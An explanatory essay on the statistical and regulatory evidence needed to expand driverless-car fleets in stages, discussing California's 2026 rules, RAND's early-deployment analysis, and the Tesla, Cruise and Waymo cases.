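If the company may expand only when this factor reaches 20, a fleet no safer than human drivers has at most a 5% chance of ever qualifying, even if the company checks after every mile. A fleet with no injuries needs 7.8 million miles to qualify, twice as many as in the ordinary zero-failure test, but each injury adds 1.8 million miles instead of ending the test. A fleet with half the human injury rate would eventually qualify, after about 25 million miles on average, whereas it would pass the ordinary test only 22% of the time.

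The same factor is a poor guide to when to stop. If the company stopped only when the factor fell to one in 20, at least five people would have to be injured first, all within about 1.2 million miles. Stopping after one injury would be too strict, because even a fleet with an eighth of the human rate has a 58% chance of injuring someone in nine million miles.

A better rule cuts back use in steps. For example, the company could return to the previous stage after one injury that its car caused, and suspend driverless operation after two. Before each stage begins, it needs to decide what would trigger a cut, how large the cut would be and what evidence would justify resuming, because after a crash it will have a strong motive, and often a plausible reason, to treat that crash as an exception.

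### Automated releases with a risk budget

Software companies routinely release an update to a few users first and then to more. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm that decides how many users to add at each stage. The company sets the total loss it will accept and the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it. The algorithm divides that chance among the stages. If the company accepts a 5% chance over ten stages, each stage gets about 0.5%.

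At each stage, the company gives the update to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. The algorithm then estimates how much of the budget is left and how much each further user might lose. From these estimates, it calculates the largest group that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget within the next stage's share of the allowed risk. The group can grow to at most half of the users, and the release stops if no group is small enough to stay within that share.

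Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations of each of five kinds of release. In four of them, losses exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, below the 5% allowed. In the fifth, the update became more harmful at every stage, and the algorithm failed to control the risk because it estimates the next stage's risk from earlier stages. A robotaxi company that expanded into harder and harder cities could underestimate its risk in the same way.

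Holding back part of the budget can also speed up a release. In simulations where an update was harmful at first and then became beneficial, a company that had saved some of its budget could expand the release faster once the update improved. LinkedIn's data scientists planned a real six-stage release without a formal budget, and their schedule roughly matched the one the algorithm produced when it saved budget for later stages.

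The basic version of the algorithm is unsuitable for rare, serious harm, because it relies on the average loss and how much losses vary between users. If none of 1,000 users has been seriously harmed, both figures are zero, and the algorithm would extend the update to half of all users. Yet by the rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be as high as three in 1,000. Li and colleagues describe an extension to other kinds of outcomes, but for rare harms a developer would also need to replace the observed average with an upper bound or a defensible prior.

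### The case for deploying early

Slow expansion also delays the benefits of a system that turns out to be safe. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, 2017) compares letting people buy automated cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the finding that allowing sales at 10% saves more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions tested, and in the long term under all of them.

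*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of RAND's 500 scenarios. In one, autonomous cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of US driving by 2060. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, autonomous cars go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt these cars faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro at the time and states that neither he nor the company influenced the report.

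Few of these lives are saved at launch. If 5% of US driving switched to cars that were 10% safer than human drivers, they would prevent about 185 of the roughly 37,000 deaths a year. Most of the gains come later, from wider adoption and from cars that improve as they drive more. By the same reasoning, launching cars that were 10% more dangerous than human drivers could also save lives overall. They would cause about 185 additional deaths a year at first, far fewer than the number better cars would later prevent under the model.

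Waymo's record suggests that a strict safety standard for mass sales of self-driving cars might delay them by much less than the assumed 20 years. Its small fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, after driving less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. But the cars carried passengers for many of those miles, so the record also supports starting early on a small scale.

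Nobody can tell before launch whether a car is 10% safer than human drivers. Showing a 10% lower death rate with 80% power would take about 51 billion miles, by the formula in *Driving to Safety*. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted method for deciding when a car has reached a safety threshold. A regulator who adopted the 10% rule would therefore have to rely on simulation, injury rates and the developer's safety case, and might approve a car that was worse than human drivers.

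An early disaster could also delay adoption. RAND quotes Kalra as warning that a backlash against a crash, even one caused by a relatively safe car, could halt the whole industry. The 2018 death in Tempe stopped Uber's testing for about nine months, but other companies carried on, so one death doesn't necessarily halt the industry.

Even if such a halt lasted 20 years, it would be a weak argument for waiting until cars are nearly perfect, because they would return at about the time the strict policy would have introduced them. They would then save roughly as many lives, unless people still distrusted them. The risk of a backlash better supports a small first stage, which makes a death early in deployment less likely and keeps most of the head start. Kalra thinks the right answer is probably somewhere between the two policies.

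The early risk also falls on different people from those who benefit most. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but nearby pedestrians and cyclists don't choose to share the road with it, and most of the lives saved in RAND's model are saved decades later. Supporters of early deployment can reply that nobody consents to human drivers either, and that a safer car reduces a risk people already face. That is a good reply if the car is known to be safer for everyone around it. It is much weaker if the car's safety is unknown, or if it is safer on average but more dangerous to cyclists.

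Starting in a few cities exposes fewer people to risk, but concentrates it on those who live there. A company could at least report injuries to pedestrians and cyclists separately at each stage, and agree in advance not to expand if either group is doing worse than it would around human drivers.

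## What must driverless cars show at each stage of deployment?

California also makes robotaxi companies expand in stages, but its stages differ by who is in the car rather than how far the fleet may drive. Under rules the California DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies for a deployment permit. It can't charge passengers during either kind of testing. Robotaxi companies also need approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers.

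### What California's mileage requirements prove

Before testing on public roads, a company must test its cars under controlled conditions that resemble those in which it intends to operate them, and decide for itself that they are safe to drive there. Each later step requires a minimum number of autonomous miles on public roads. The upper bounds in this table come from the rule of three and assume no failures, though California doesn't require a failure-free record.

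| To apply for | Miles for ordinary cars | Upper bound, failures per million miles | Miles for heavy trucks | Upper bound, failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a safety driver | 60 | 500,000 with a safety driver | 6 |
| Driverless deployment | 50,000 more, driverless | 60 | 500,000 more, driverless | 6 |
| A new area, type of road or other major change | 25,000 | 120 | 250,000 | 12 |

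An upper bound of 60 injuries per million miles is nearly 80 times RAND's figure for human drivers, and the same bound for deaths is about 5,000 times the human rate. Cars that injured people ten times as often as human drivers would still have a 68% chance of driving 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, and a 2% chance of doing so over the 500,000 miles required for trucks. If safety drivers prevented 90% of injuries during the first 50,000 miles, the bound for the car alone would be 600 injuries per million miles.

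Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that California is the only state to require a specific number of test miles, despite research showing that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate safety. The required miles are too few to establish how often a car will cause deaths or injuries, but they can reveal common faults. If a fault occurs once every 10,000 miles on average, there is a 99% chance that it will appear at least once in 50,000 miles. The requirement can therefore keep an obviously immature car from advancing to the next stage.

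The application contains the rest of the evidence. For driverless testing, the California DMV requires a report of autonomous miles driven, along with the past year's system failures, collisions and hard-braking events. A company that wants to deploy driverless cars must also report each time one of its cars stopped in a traffic lane and needed a person to move it. At every stage, the company describes its safety case, including how it tests for dangers that nobody has identified yet. For the driverless stages, it also gives details of remote assistance, such as the average and longest communication delays between the car and the assistant.

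The California DMV receives a description of the safety case and its evidence, but not necessarily the evidence itself. It can ask for more and consult outside experts. Under its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it must then be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define this term. Two officials could therefore agree on every number in an application and still reach different decisions.

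The changes that require an amended deployment permit don't include enlarging the fleet or replacing the software that drives the cars, though both matter a great deal for risk. Ten robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year would complete the 50,000 driverless test miles in about five weeks, while a deployed fleet of 1,000 would cover the same distance in about nine hours. The department can limit a fleet's size if it sees a problem, but by then the cars are already on the road. Driving on a new type of road requires 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case, but new driving software doesn't automatically require either.

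### What other authorities ask for

The US federal government collects most of its evidence after deployment. Companies don't need federal approval of their driving software before deploying it. They certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal equipment standards, report crashes to NHTSA and recall vehicles with safety defects. The proposed SELF-DRIVE Act would stop states from restricting automated cars whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. In May 2026, Sidley described the bill as pending, with uncertain prospects. If it became law, it could put California's mileage requirements in doubt, and much would depend on who checked the safety case.

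Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Road data can't test this standard directly, because they don't separate careful drivers from others. The government planned to allow pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026 and to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

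One solution is to model the careful driver and compare the car with that model in particular situations. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. Its guidance includes a model driver for situations such as another car cutting in. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the model driver would have avoided the collision, the automated car should too. Engineers can run such a test thousands of times in simulation, but the results don't show how the car would handle situations the test leaves out.

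In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation that would also cover driverless cars. It relies on a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring once the cars are in use. Like California's rules, it combines several kinds of evidence, but it has no equivalent of the 50,000 miles.

China's national government approves car models, while cities decide much of what robotaxis may do. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved its first two models that can drive themselves on specified roads, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. Both need a driver who can take over, so the approvals are not evidence about driverless cars. Beijing has used smaller steps for robotaxis than California has. Companies in Beijing moved the safety operator from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, then to the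 back seat, and finally out of the car, which lets problems emerge while an operator is still in the car.

### How companies decide that a car is ready

Companies drive far more than these minimums before they deploy, so the more demanding decision is usually their own. Waymo applies its twelve published release criteria to each new version of its software, which partly fills the gap in California's rules. The criteria need different kinds of evidence:

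- For the predicted collision rate, Waymo can simulate ordinary driving and compare the result with its human benchmark.
- To judge how well the car avoids sudden collisions, it can stage dangerous situations in simulation or on a track and compare the car with a model of an attentive driver.
- Records of real and simulated driving can show how often the car breaks traffic rules, passes too close to a cyclist or stops where it shouldn't.
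- Cybersecurity depends mostly on engineering analysis and attempted attacks, because a clean record says little about an attack that nobody has tried yet.

A release could do well on the first two criteria and badly on the third. For example, driving into an empty construction zone barely affects a predicted collision rate, because the car hits nothing. Waymo's reviewers could still reject the release, but outsiders can't tell how bad a result on one criterion would have to be for them to reject it.

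Other developers also combine several kinds of evidence. Practitioners interviewed by Song and colleagues used requirements, coverage, success rates and engineering experience to decide when to move to the next phase of testing, and none had a universal threshold. One treated certification tests as a minimum and human driving statistics as a higher standard for cars in use. Another organised the evidence into a formal safety argument but still found it hard to define "safe enough" in its top-level claim.

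Two of the nine also waited until a system had driven enough miles and its behaviour stayed consistent with their expectations before considering it ready to progress. This works for common events. If a car brakes hard once every 100 miles, 50,000 miles contain about 500 such events, enough to measure their rate to within 9%. The same miles may contain no injuries, so the data can look stable long before there are enough to estimate the risk of serious harm.

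Two interviewees said that schedules and equipment limit how much testing gets done, and that teams sometimes have to accept known limitations. One described critical failures that appear only occasionally and that engineers can't reproduce, even under identical conditions. The interviewees had no general solution for such failures. A team in that position must either delay the release over a fault it can't find or release a car that it knows has failed.

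None of the nine worked in the United States, and most of their companies make cars rather than run robotaxi services, so their answers may not describe how Waymo, Zoox or Tesla decide. Still, Waymo's criteria leave a similar amount to judgement.

### How Tesla removed its monitors

Tesla has gone through the stages in a different order from the one California requires, and has usually published its evidence after each step. It began carrying invited passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a monitor in the passenger seat. It published no safety case or crash rate to support the launch. In September it moved the monitor to the driver's seat for highway trips.

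In October 2025 Tesla told investors that its Austin cars had driven about 250,000 miles. In December it began testing with nobody in the car, and in January 2026 it started giving some passengers rides without a safety monitor on board. Those miles were far too few to show that the cars matched human drivers, and all of them were driven with a monitor on board. Tesla may have had much better evidence internally, including simulations and driving data from its customers' cars, but outsiders couldn't check it.

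Tesla did limit the first unsupervised stage. Elluswamy said that it would mix a few unsupervised cars into the monitored fleet and raise their share over time. This is sensible because both groups drive the same streets with similar software. Comparing their crash rates would therefore give better evidence of the monitors' effect than comparing different companies' fleets in San Francisco did. Outsiders could make the comparison within Tesla's fleet only if Tesla published the miles and crashes of each group.

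In April, about three months after the first rides without monitors, Tesla claimed "zero incidents." The first mileage total came in July, when Fox Business reported it from an earnings call, and the safety report came in October. By October the evidence was much stronger, but it could only justify continuing and expanding a service Tesla had already started.

Texas, like every other state except California, sets no minimum number of test miles. Supporters of Tesla's approach can argue that it put few people at risk and produced real evidence quickly, and that the 50,000 miles California requires would have proved little. The stronger objection is about disclosure, because if a company publishes its evidence before removing the monitor, others can find a mistake in it before anyone gets hurt.

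### How Cruise lost its permits

California has restricted companies' permission to run driverless cars in steps, as well as withdrawing it. In August 2023, state regulators allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. While the DMV investigated, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

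On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, though the company could still test with safety drivers. The agency found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise employees had played a video of the crash for officials but hadn't told them about the dragging. Cruise commissioned an investigation, which later found that the employees had tried to show the whole video and that connection problems may have kept officials from seeing the end.

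The crash revealed a fault in how Cruise's car behaved after a collision, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct it. A software update could not repair the damage from failing to disclose the crash. Regulators depend on companies for crash descriptions, mileage and safety cases, so one important omission makes all of that evidence less credible, including evidence about unrelated risks. Under the 2026 rules, the California DMV can immediately suspend a company's deployment permit for misrepresenting safety information. Cruise never returned to carrying passengers without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

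### Why California barred Waymo from freeways

Waymo's case is harder because its injury record on city streets is far better than its benchmark for human drivers. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, Fortune reported that month.

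KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that Waymo's cars also drove into active construction zones on May 18. The department then imposed restrictions, and Waymo took corrective action. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them from entering such zones again. The department's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, attributed the November decision to "recurring incursions" into places where people were working.

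Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that after the order, Waymo paused freeway rides for the second time in 2026, in every market and not just California. Waymo kept driving on city streets. At the end of November, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which still had no fix. California can immediately suspend cars with an open recall of their driving system, so a recall can affect a permit even without a crash.

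The California DMV can impose an immediate restriction, before investigating, if it finds an imminent hazard. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the rules, defines this as a condition with "a substantial likelihood" that somebody may be severely injured before an investigation is complete. The test doesn't involve a crash rate. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that it has corrected the problem, but the rules don't specify how many miles or tests that takes.

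### Should one event outweigh a good crash rate?

The best argument for the restriction is that Waymo's published crash rate leaves out freeways, so it was never evidence about this fault. Even a freeway crash rate would be weak evidence, because closures make up a small part of freeway driving and a car can enter one without hitting anybody. Three cars also entered the same closure, which suggests a fault in their shared software or maps.

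The fact that an incursion happened again after the recall matters more than the incursion did. Suppose an official was 80% confident after the June recall that the problem was fixed. The chance of another incursion by November might be 2% if the fix worked and perhaps 60% if it didn't. After the November incursion, the official's confidence in the fix should fall to 12%. Millions of safe miles on city streets would hardly change that result, because Waymo's cars would have driven them just as safely whether or not the fix worked.

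The lack of injuries is also weak reassurance. If we count May and November as two episodes, the chance that such an episode injures someone could still be as high as 78% (the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound). Whether anyone was hurt depended partly on where the workers happened to be standing.

On the other hand, any large fleet will eventually do something alarming, however safe it is. Human drivers enter construction zones too, and crashes in US work zones kill roughly 900 people a year, but regulators don't bar human drivers from freeways. A regulator who reacts to every alarming video could keep safer cars off the road.

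A restriction can also cause deaths or injuries. If it moved a million freeway miles a week back to human drivers for six months, and the robotaxis would have prevented one injury crash every two million miles, it would lead to 13 additional injury crashes. Waymo could argue this much more persuasively if it published a comparison with human drivers on freeways. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell whether the restriction would increase injury crashes, reduce them or make no difference.

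The restriction seems justified, mainly because it covers only the roads where the fault appeared and leaves Waymo free to drive on the city streets where its record is strong. The same incursions would be a poor reason to ban its cars everywhere, because the crash rate on those city streets is direct evidence of safety there and would deserve much more weight.

Waymo could also test a fix without waiting for millions of freeway miles, because the evidence depends on how many closures its cars encounter. By the rule of three, if the cars encountered about 300 varied closures without trying to enter one, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that they try to enter fewer than 1% of them. Waymo could stage some closures on a track and have its cars encounter others on the road with a safety driver on board. Engineers could count every attempt to enter a closure as a failure, even if the safety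 driver stopped the car in time.
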